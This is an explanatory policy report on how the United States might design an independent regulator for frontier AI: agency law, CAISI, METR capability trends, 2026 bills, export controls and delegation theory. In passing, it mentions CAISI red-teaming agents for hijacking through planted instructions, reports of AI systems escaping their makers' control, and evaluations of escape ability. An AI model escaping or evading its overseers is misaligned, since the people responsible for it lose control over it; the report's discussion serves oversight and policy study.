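# Designing an independent AI regulator: legal discretion, technical expertise and the cost of public talent

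## What a regulator is and who oversees advanced AI in the United States now

A regulator is a public body with legal authority to make companies in an industry follow rules. The United States has regulators for many industries, including aircraft, medicines, banks, cars, broadcasting and nuclear power, but none covers the development of advanced AI. As of December 2026, the federal government has a small testing centre, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with AI developers by agreement. Several older agencies have authority over particular uses of AI, and a few states have passed their own laws. Many lawmakers, researchers and heads of AI companies want a stronger public body that is independent, understands the technology and can act faster than a legislature. It would need legal powers, room to use its judgement, and specialists, whom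 AI companies pay far more than governments do.

The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them and the size of the developer. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and help plan a cyberattack, so it does not fit neatly within the remit of the agency for medicines or the one for computer security. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

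### How Congress makes a regulator

Congress creates US regulators by ordinary legislation. The Constitution neither establishes them nor sets out how to create them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (2021), the Supreme Court has generally accepted that Congress has broad authority to create agencies and design their basic structure and operations. An agency is a government body that carries out a law passed by the legislature. The law gives the agency a task and the power to make some of the decisions involved. Lawyers call this transfer of power delegation. An agency has only the authority that a statute delegates to it, so a body that Congress has told only to study a problem cannot order anyone to fix it.

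A president or a cabinet secretary can also set up an office inside an existing department without waiting for Congress. This is quick, but the office can use only the powers the department already has, and a later secretary can rename it, move it or close it.

Most federal agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which divides their formal decisions into rulemaking and adjudication. Rulemaking sets a general standard for the future, while adjudication decides a particular party's case, such as whether a company keeps its licence. According to the Heritage Foundation's *A Note on Administrative Agencies*, agencies normally investigate before doing either, and every regulation or ruling must rest on a valid delegation from Congress and the agency's own factual findings, serve the public interest or a public need, and follow the required procedures.

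The best known of those procedures is notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and answers them before the rule becomes binding. This can be very slow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law’s Fourth Settlement*, cites a recent revision of the national air-quality standard for fine particles. Officials took three years to change one number, about as long as the federal centre that tests frontier models has existed. They worked through 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

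Car safety regulation shows the full sequence. In 1966 Congress passed a statute calling for motor vehicle safety standards that were practicable, met the need for safety and used objective terms. It left officials to write the standards, a job that now belongs to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its rules include limits on the forces that a crash-test dummy may suffer in a collision. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how NHTSA officials inspect cars by running them into walls with dummies inside, analysing the results and sharing them with the public. If they find a safety defect, they can order the manufacturer to recall the cars. The last step is a penalty, such as the $35 million that General Motors agreed to pay in 2014 for its delay in reporting a deadly fault in its ignition switches.

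A carmaker that thinks NHTSA has gone beyond its statute can take the agency to court, and courts have recently become stricter with agencies. Caputo recounts that in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. In another case that year, the Court barred agencies from imposing some civil penalties through their in-house tribunals.

Regulators have different powers. Carmakers, which NHTSA regulates, certify their own vehicles and can sell them without prior approval, but a drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Saying that AI needs "a regulator" therefore leaves most of the design undecided.

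### Independence, expertise and discretion

Proposals for an AI regulator nearly always call it independent. The word has at least three meanings in this debate, and an agency may be independent in one sense but not the others.

When American lawyers call an agency independent, they usually mean independent of the president. Bloomberg Government's *How Trump Is Coming for US Independent Regulators* sets out the broadest usage, which covers any executive body that does not report to a cabinet secretary, including non-regulators such as NASA and the CIA. The narrower usage covers only bodies with regulatory power over markets, utilities or workplaces, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* describes the features that distinguish these agencies. One is removal protection, a legal provision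 that lets the president dismiss an official only for stated causes. Another is leadership by a board or commission instead of a single head. Some agencies may also send proposed legislation to Congress without clearing it with the White House budget office, or issue rules without central review. For ninety years, much of the agencies' independence rested on removal protection. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent behind it in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so anyone drafting a law to create a new regulator can no longer count on it.

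Independence from the regulated companies is harder to write into a statute. Political scientists use the term regulatory capture for a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on the firms for information, or may have worked for them and hope to do so again, which critics call the revolving door. Officials already depend heavily on AI companies for information. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims about AI systems rely entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by outside testers the companies pick. This slightly overstates the dependence, because CAISI also tests models, but CAISI has stopped publishing its findings.

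Some industries police themselves through a self-regulatory organization, a private body that is funded by the industry and sets and enforces its rules under the supervision of a government agency. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The last meaning of independence is freedom from yearly budget politics. Most agencies can spend only what Congress appropriates each year, so a hostile committee can deprive a regulator of money without changing its statute. Several financial regulators are funded in other ways. The Federal Reserve, for example, uses its own earnings. The Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023) lists funding, along with structure, as something that frees regulators from day-to-day political pressure. It notes that policy may become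 more technical and less partisan, "for better or worse", while the regulators answer less to elected officials. An AI regulator funded by fees from the companies it regulates would need less from Congress, but it would then have a reason to care about those companies' prosperity.

Expertise means having staff who can judge technical evidence for themselves. For a frontier model, they would have to design an evaluation, read the developer's own results and notice where a test has missed something. CAISI's parent body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement laboratory. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, lists software engineers, AI research scientists, experts in cybersecurity and biosecurity, structural biologists, and people who can tell whether a measurement is valid. AI companies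 compete for many of the same people. The government pays most of its professional staff on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, whose top grade is GS-15. To offer more, an agency generally needs a special pay authority, which is legal permission to pay certain staff outside that scale.

Statutory discretion is the range of choices that a law expressly leaves to an agency. When Congress asked for "practicable" car safety standards, it left officials to decide what was practicable, within limits that a court could enforce.

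The case for a regulator combines expertise with discretion because neither is worth much alone. If Congress fixed the tests for frontier models in statute, even the best evaluators would have to keep applying them after newer models had made them obsolete, until Congress found time to amend the law. Officials with wide discretion who could not follow the evidence would end up relying on the companies' claims or guessing. Caputo traces this argument to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads because judges and legislators could not handle rate-setting with enough speed or sophistication.

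The main objection comes from the same history. As an agency becomes more expert, its decisions become harder for the courts, Congress and the public to follow, and so harder to check. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap", and quotes Justice John Paul Stevens's admission during the Supreme Court's deliberations over a technical pollution case: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A judge who defers for that reason provides little oversight. Caputo thinks the present Court is broadly right that accountability has eroded but wrong about the remedy, because its rulings weaken expert government just as risks from advanced AI call for more of it. One can agree that accountability has eroded without agreeing that the Court's remedy is wrong. Either way, a proposal for an AI regulator that relies on expert judgement should explain how non-experts will check that judgement.

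### Who oversees frontier models in December 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing the United States has to a federal overseer of frontier models. The Commerce Department founded it in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration rebranded it as CAISI in June 2025 (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

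Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on frontier AI, and the administration's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks. Its work is mostly measurement. According to NIST, CAISI's staff evaluate what models can do in areas that matter for national security, such as whether a model can find software weaknesses and develop ways to exploit them, and how well it can predict and design biological molecules. The staff also attack AI agents to learn whether an outsider could take them over with planted instructions or get around their safeguards. They assess foreign models, draft voluntary guidelines, and study testing methods, including how to state the uncertainty in a score.

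Leading developers voluntarily let CAISI test their models before release. No statute established the centre or requires developers to give it access to their models. CAISI cannot demand documents, delay a release or fine anyone. If an evaluation found something alarming, its staff could only tell the developer and the rest of the government.

In 2026 the president expanded this arrangement but kept it voluntary. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It centres on classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities, which the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Officials use the benchmarking process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before its wider release, according to the Washington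 Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Ropes & Gray regards this as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The order still falls well short of regulation. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) points to a clause stating that the order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

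The administration settled the details of its AI framework in August. Companies were to share previews of powerful new models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). By 10 September the White House had still not released the text, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported, so outsiders could not check a developer's conduct against it. Also in September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported.

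CAISI's legal position was the same in early November as in October. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a bill to write the centre into law had cleared a House committee in June, but St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, found no vote on AI regulation in prospect as of mid-September. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, which would change whom they answer to. CAISI belongs to a cabinet department, needs companies' consent to test their models, and runs on a yearly appropriation of about $10 million, so the Associated Press overstates its independence by still describing it as "an independent division" of the Commerce Department.

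The White House also says that Trump has established a Super Intelligence Force. A presidential task force may coordinate agencies' work, but only a statute can give it power over companies.

Other federal agencies do have such powers over particular uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews software that works as a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives customers about its AI product. NHTSA's authority over cars extends to the software that drives them, and Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 to change their driver-assistance system after an NHTSA investigation. Because these powers apply to specific products and practices, they give no agency a general right to examine a frontier model before anyone has built it into a product such as a car or a medical device.

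Some states have acted to fill that gap. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are all directed at frontier models. Congress can override state laws with federal law, which is called pre-emption. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws. The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

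## Deciding whether a new body is needed

The usual argument for an AI regulator is that AI improves faster than Congress legislates, so Congress should set up a body once and leave later decisions to it. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, while in the last four years AI models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of those companies, so his comparison needs checking against a measurement from outside the industry.

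METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the most widely cited measure of AI progress. Its researchers give models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rate each task by how long it took skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

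A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed by the end of it lapses. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times over a whole Congress. That is roughly a hundredfold increase, from 27 hours to some 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If it were off by 10% either way, growth over two years would still be between about 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis also did not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder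 tasks, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

The hundredfold figure is a limited guide to both real-world ability and danger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. Progress is also weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Nor does danger rise in proportion to the length of the software tasks a model can do. It might rise suddenly when a model first learns to break into a certain kind of computer system, or it might hardly rise at all.

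The trend does matter for any rule that names particular tests or thresholds. If Congress had written a list of evaluations into a statute in March 2025, it would have chosen them with models that had a time horizon of about an hour in mind. Other duties, such as reporting serious incidents, keeping records or admitting inspectors, would make as much sense after seven doublings as before, and Congress can write those itself. The speed argument therefore supports delegating only the parts of a law that go out of date, a narrower conclusion than its advocates usually draw.

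Waiting can also have advantages. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but couldn't tell what form they would take, and thought that early legislation might impose pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. The company backed disclosure laws first, so that regulators would have evidence later. It now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules.

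### AI bills in Congress in 2026

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the main safety measures, several of them bipartisan. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. Their bill would also have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it support among Democrats and safety advocates. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department. A House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would have required a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of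 Homeland Security order shutdowns. None had enough support to reach a floor vote.

The Senate's most senior effort also stalled. Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. In late September Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By then the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing dealt with the electricity costs of data centres, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

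The main cause was disagreement rather than procedure. Congress can move quickly when its leaders agree, as in 2008, when it passed a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for one. In 2026 they disagreed about whether to act at all. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would give China the lead. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected the word "hoax", still wanted the industry to write the first rules and Congress to put some of them into law afterwards. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. Only Congress can give a new regulator its powers, so these disagreements would also hold up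 a bill to create one.

The proposals became more ambitious after the election. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills as of 4 December: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of Trahan's bill. Each would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would pre-empt stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. If the bills do not pass within weeks, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again in January, in a Congress that Democrats control.

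### Whether an agency would be faster

An agency that could act only by making formal rules would not be much faster than Congress. Agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days for public comment, and the White House may then take up to 90 days, or longer with an extension, to review an important rule. Drafting the proposal and answering the comments take most of the time. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined sixteen significant rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. Four years is the length of two Congresses and, at METR's rate, enough time for more than thirteen doublings, or about ten-thousandfold growth, though that is too far ahead for anyone to trust the trend.

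The rule on reporting cyberattacks shows what takes time in rulemaking. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after attacks such as the one on the Colonial Pipeline had shown how much the government relied on companies to volunteer information. Congress itself set the deadlines of 72 hours for reporting a serious incident and 24 hours for reporting a ransom payment, but it largely left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define the "covered entities" that have to report.

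CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024. Many comments asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a closer fit with other agencies' reporting rules, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The agency missed its statutory deadline of October 2025, and a shutdown of its parent department added to the delay, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA also missed the September 2026 target and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October. A week later, Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) still described the rule's scope as open, and on 10 November the rule was still under review. More than four years after the law passed, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

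An AI regulator would probably face less delay than CIRCIA has. CIRCIA applies to hundreds of thousands of organisations, including hospitals, water companies and banks, and each industry had its own reasons to ask for an exemption. A rule on frontier models would apply to a handful of developers, whom Congress could define in the statute. But those developers are rich and have good lawyers, so the rule could still take a long time.

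While the CIRCIA rule was pending, CISA easily revised its voluntary reporting form. The new version, announced on 9 November, has more detailed questions about how attackers got in. An agency can usually revise a form, a test method or guidance far more quickly than a binding rule. If a statute already gives it the power, it can also inspect a company or issue an order in a particular case without first making a general rule. The speed argument is strongest for these decisions. Congress can also make rulemaking faster, within legal limits.

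Drafters can also lose the advantage by writing a slow timetable into the statute. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the law passed, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At METR's rate, that is five doublings, or 32-fold growth. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills but call the delay its biggest problem.

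### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the federal government restricted access to frontier AI models without waiting for a new statute. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreign countries and foreign citizens. Claims Journal reported the following month that the administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models and that Anthropic had temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic may have done so because an online service can't quickly check every customer's nationality. OpenAI also made significant changes to its new Sol model at the government's request before releasing it.

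Officials were worried about cyberattacks. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models had alarmed the government and business leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI objected that the government's response was excessive for the safety issues officials said they had identified. Both companies lose money when a release is late, so one would expect them to object. But Amodei shares the concern about cyberattacks, writing that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, showed that frontier models pose "very real risks to cybersecurity".

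Officials could reasonably reply that they used the power they had. CAISI could not stop a release, while export controls were already law and took effect immediately.

Export controls are still a poor substitute for a law on AI safety. They determine who may receive a technology, but give officials no general power to make a developer run an evaluation or repair a fault, and they do little about a dangerous user who is an American citizen. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call the June order a "kill switch" and criticise the power behind it as opaque and unfettered. Outsiders could not judge whether the response was excessive because there was no published standard for what makes a model too dangerous.

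The dispute was more about how the government should be able to block a model than whether it should. Amodei wants it to have that power, limited to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that would speed up the other three. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Hawley said he would like to "put a little more process around" the administration's informal testing and "firm it up". A statute could do this by specifying the risks, the evidence an official needs, who decides and the company's right of appeal. Beier and MacCarthy add that such a law would achieve little if officials could still get round it with an export order, so Congress would have to hold export decisions to the same standards.

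The episode soon led to proposals for a regulator. In July the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It would create an independent body, modelled on the stockbrokers' Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, thought the push for government approval of models was already "tying" the country "in knots" while Chinese developers caught up.

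Five months later the administration was still improvising. Its presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the licensing system in Schiff's bill as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. If they are right, the United States already has a kind of pre-release approval, but no statute defines the authority of the officials who run it.

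### One regulator or many

Congress could put AI oversight on a legal footing without creating a new body. It could give existing agencies more power, rely on the courts, leave the matter to the states, or combine these approaches.

An early argument for a single agency came in July 2023, when three AI experts testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. MeriTalk reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected AI to eventually produce most of the country's economic output and thought it needed an overall regulator. But a huge industry doesn't necessarily need a single regulator, since several federal agencies share the job of regulating finance.

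Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, gave two better reasons. He said Congress could not write every protection into law because nobody knew what rules would be necessary in one, two or three years. He also said ten agencies would find it hard to coordinate with other countries, which need one American body to talk to. The first is a good argument for delegation, but Congress could delegate to an existing agency as easily as to a new one. It could also name an existing agency as the lead in international talks. Bengio granted that agility is difficult for governments and called an agency "at least a tool towards that goal". Amodei, the third witness, said he was agnostic between a new agency and wider powers for existing ones, as long as it happened fast. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, favoured an agency and wanted it to fund research into countermeasures as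 well as write rules. More than three years later, Congress has neither created a new agency nor widened the powers of existing ones.

*The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, published that same year by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sets out the main objection. R Street argues that the case for any new agency rests on specialisation, so its advocates must name expertise that existing agencies lack. It accepts that AI has a common technical core, but says the risks of AI in policing are nothing like the risks in music, and the people who understand each field already work in dozens of agencies. It warns that an agency with authority over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator". R Street also objects that industry could capture a new agency. It thinks the danger is greatest for agencies that regulate a single industry,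 because the leading firms can help to write rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

R Street's shadow-legislator objection is persuasive against the agency that Russell seemed to have in mind, but much weaker against the bodies proposed in 2026, which would deal with a few developers and a short list of severe risks. Those risks also call for expertise that is hard to find in the sector agencies. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control, requires knowing a good deal about AI as well as about biology or computer security. But narrowing the agency's job makes the capture problem worse. A regulator that watches only a handful of firms, all of which employ the kind of people it needs to hire, is close to the case R Street worries about most, and supporters of a narrow body have not yet answered that objection.

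R Street would rather strengthen the agencies that already know an industry. The fullest version of that idea would give every agency its own AI specialists and clear authority over AI in its field. The Food and Drug Administration already knows how a wrong diagnosis hurts a patient, and NHTSA knows how cars crash. Both also have legal powers, staff and long experience with lawsuits, and the government would not have to spend a year finding offices and appointing a director.

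This plan is weak because a frontier model's most serious dangers may never involve a regulated product. No sector agency is responsible for a general-purpose model that helps an amateur attack a power grid. Specialists are also scarce. If a dozen agencies each tried to build a team able to evaluate frontier models, most would fail, and the rest would repeat one another's tests. R Street itself concedes that collecting technical expertise in one place may have some advantage. A sensible compromise would be for one centre to evaluate the models and share its results, while the sector agencies decide what those results mean for medicines, cars or banks.

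Liability would need no regulator. If a developer must pay for the harm its model does, it has a reason to find the dangers itself, and it is likely to know more about its model than any official. Nobody has to predict the right rule in advance, because a court looks at what went wrong. The SAFE AI Act includes a version of this, making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But lawsuits are slow, and it can be hard to prove that a particular model caused a particular loss. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and so has no further financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

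The best argument for leaving the matter to the states is that they have acted. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier models while Congress was debating. The Illinois law, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, was the first to require yearly outside audits. States can also try different rules and see which work. The states' limits are most obvious in national security. State officials normally lack access to classified intelligence about foreign hackers, and few states could afford a laboratory to test frontier models. Developers also release the same model nationwide, so the strictest large state may in practice set the rule for people who never voted for its legislature. Beier and MacCarthy would give the federal government sole authority over biological weapons and cybersecurity, and leave consumer protection, local data privacy and injury lawsuits to the states.

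These remedies are more compatible than the debate suggests. The case for a central body is strongest for decisions that must be made before a model's release, that concern harms too large for a court to put right, and that require expertise or intelligence few other agencies could obtain. Sector agencies, courts and states are better placed to handle most other decisions.

### A test for a proposed body

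Five questions will show whether a particular proposal needs a new body.

1. What decision would it make that no agency can lawfully make now? Requiring a developer to hand over a model for testing before release would count. Punishing false advertising would not, because the Federal Trade Commission already does it.
2. Could an existing agency do the job if Congress gave it the power and the money? The obvious candidate is CAISI, which already has evaluators and working relations with the developers.
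3. What could the body do in its first month, and what would have to wait for a rule? If the statute leaves open who is covered, CIRCIA is a fair warning.
4. Could it replace an outdated evaluation without going back to Congress or through years of rulemaking?
5. Would officials still be able to bypass it, as they could with another export order?

If a proposal has no answer to the first question, the problem needs a different remedy, such as a bigger budget for an existing agency or a change in liability law. If the answer to the second question is yes, Congress can probably get results sooner by expanding the existing agency.

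## Deciding how much judgement to hand to experts

A proposal can pass all five tests and still leave open which choices Congress should write into the law and which it should leave to the agency's staff. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) compare this choice to a company's decision to make a part or buy it. Writing the details takes time and knowledge that members of Congress are short of, while leaving the details to the agency gives influence to people whose goals may differ from theirs.

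Their two examples are airline safety and tax. Congress is happy to delegate airline safety because it is technical, nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and politicians get little credit for safe flights but a lot of blame for accidents. Tax law also takes expertise, but a tax break for a well-organised industry is politically valuable, so Congress writes the details itself.

### The arithmetic of delegation

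Political scientists often analyse this choice with a small mathematical model. Each possible result of a policy is a point on a line, and the result Congress wants is zero. The actual result is the policy plus a shock that is unknown at the time Congress votes. For a law on frontier models, the shock might include a new ability that no test covers or a safeguard that turns out not to work. The shock averages zero, so on average it doesn't shift the result in either direction. Congress's loss is the square of the distance between the result and zero, so a miss of 3 produces nine times the loss of a miss of 1.

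Suppose Congress writes the policy into the statute. Because the shock averages zero, the best fixed policy is also zero. The result then equals the shock, and the loss equals the shock squared, so Congress's average loss is the variance of the shock, σ².

Now suppose Congress delegates. The agency's staff study the problem and estimate the shock before they act. They want the result to be d instead of zero, so they choose a policy equal to d minus their estimate. This cancels the shock except for the part they failed to foresee, and the result is d plus their error. Squaring that gives d² + 2d × error + error². If the error averages zero, the middle term disappears. The average of the squared error is the variance that the staff's knowledge leaves over, written r. Delegation therefore costs Congress d² + r, and it pays when

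d² + r < σ².

Moving r to the other side gives d² < σ² − r. The left-hand side is what Congress loses because the staff have different goals, which political scientists call policy drift. The right-hand side is the value of the staff's knowledge.

With σ² = 9, d = 1 and r = 1, Congress's loss is 2 if it delegates and 9 if it sets a fixed rule, so it should delegate. If the agency loses its experts and r rises to 8.5, the loss from delegation rises to 9.5, which is worse than the fixed rule, even though the statute and the agency's goals haven't changed. The largest difference in goals, d, that Congress should accept falls from about 2.8 to about 0.7. If the agency knew no more than Congress, r would equal σ², and any difference in goals would make delegation worse than the fixed rule.

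Congress can also delegate within limits. Epstein and O'Halloran give the example of a farm law that lets officials set price supports anywhere between 60% and 90% of a benchmark. Such limits let officials respond to ordinary shocks while restricting how far they can pursue their own goals. But if a very large shock calls for a response outside the range, officials cannot provide it.

To see whether Congress behaves this way, Epstein and O'Halloran examined 257 major laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They scored each law from 0 to 1 by taking the share of its main provisions that delegated authority and subtracting for constraints such as time limits, reporting duties and appeals. The average was only 0.18. Twenty-five laws, many of them on tax, Social Security or the minimum wage, delegated nothing. The highest scores tended to go to laws on defence, the environment and health. Congress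 delegated more on complex subjects. It delegated less when the president's party did not control both chambers, with scores falling by about 0.04, roughly a fifth of the average.

The scores are rough because they give every provision the same weight, however important, and the main measure of complexity is the number of committee hearings, which may also reflect controversy. They also show when Congress delegates, but not whether delegating leads to better results. Still, the finding on divided government is a warning for AI, because the Democrats who take over Congress in January may be reluctant to delegate to Trump's officials just when the technical case for doing so is strong.

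### How fast change affects the case

The longer a rule goes without revision, the further the world can move away from it. Suppose each year brings an independent shock with a variance of 9, and the shocks add up. By the fourth year, the total variance is 36 for a rule that has not been revised. If an agency updates its policy each year, and d and r are still 1, Congress's loss stays at 2, so the agency's advantage over the fixed rule grows from 7 in the first year to 34 in the fourth.

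Delegation can help even when the agency knows nothing that Congress doesn't. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, model a legislature that needs a supermajority to change a statute. When a shock changes a policy's effects, everyone sees it immediately, but legislators who like the new effects can block a correction. Because all legislators dislike large swings in a policy's effects, a supermajority may agree in advance to let an agency adjust the policy, even though it could not agree on a new policy itself. Callander and Krehbiel add that the winning coalition usually shapes the arrangement to its own advantage, so some of the swings remain.

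Only unpredictable change counts towards σ², such as the arrival of a dangerous ability that Congress couldn't have foreseen. σ² excludes steady trends because Congress can write a formula for them, such as a computation threshold that rises each year.

Fast change also makes expertise outdated. If σ² rises to 36 but r rises to 35 because the staff fall behind, an agency with d = 1 does no better than a fixed rule. Rapid progress in AI therefore strengthens the case for delegation only if the agency's knowledge keeps up, which requires people who know how to test new models and regular access to those models.

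### Why officials become experts

The arithmetic treats r as fixed, but officials decide whether to acquire the knowledge that lowers it. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty 2007) models that decision. In the model, "zealots" care about the results of policy and "slackers" care only about material rewards such as pay. Congress can't tell which is which. It first decides how much discretion to give a new official, who then chooses whether to put in the effort to become an expert. Later the official can stay or leave for a better-paid job, and Congress decides how much discretion to give those who stay.

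Slackers, who don't care about the policy, never make the effort to learn because it earns them nothing, and they leave for higher pay elsewhere. Zealots, who do care, make the effort if they expect to keep their jobs and to have enough discretion to use what they learn. Discretion therefore substitutes for pay only among zealots.

There are two stable outcomes. In one, Congress gives officials no discretion because they lack expertise, and without discretion they don't acquire it. In the other, which Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence", Congress grants discretion, and the zealots become experts and stay in their jobs. Congress cannot get the neutral experts that civil-service reformers hoped for, who would master a subject and faithfully carry out whatever the legislature wanted.

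With the earlier numbers, a neutral expert (d = 0, r = 1) would give Congress a loss of 1. If the people willing to become experts have d = 2, the loss is 5, which is still better than the 9 from a fixed rule. At d = 3 the loss is 10, and Congress should write the fixed rule instead. An AI regulator would face this problem when hiring. Someone who takes a large pay cut to test frontier models may do it because they fear a catastrophe, or because they want American companies to stay ahead. A person with either motive could be an excellent evaluator but have different goals from Congress.

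Politicized competence breaks down if officials' jobs are too insecure, outside pay is too high or their goals are too far from the legislature's. It also breaks down if nearly everyone is a zealot, because each can then leave it to a successor to become an expert. Job security is already weakening. Caputo notes that the executive branch has reclassified some career officials so that it can dismiss them at will.

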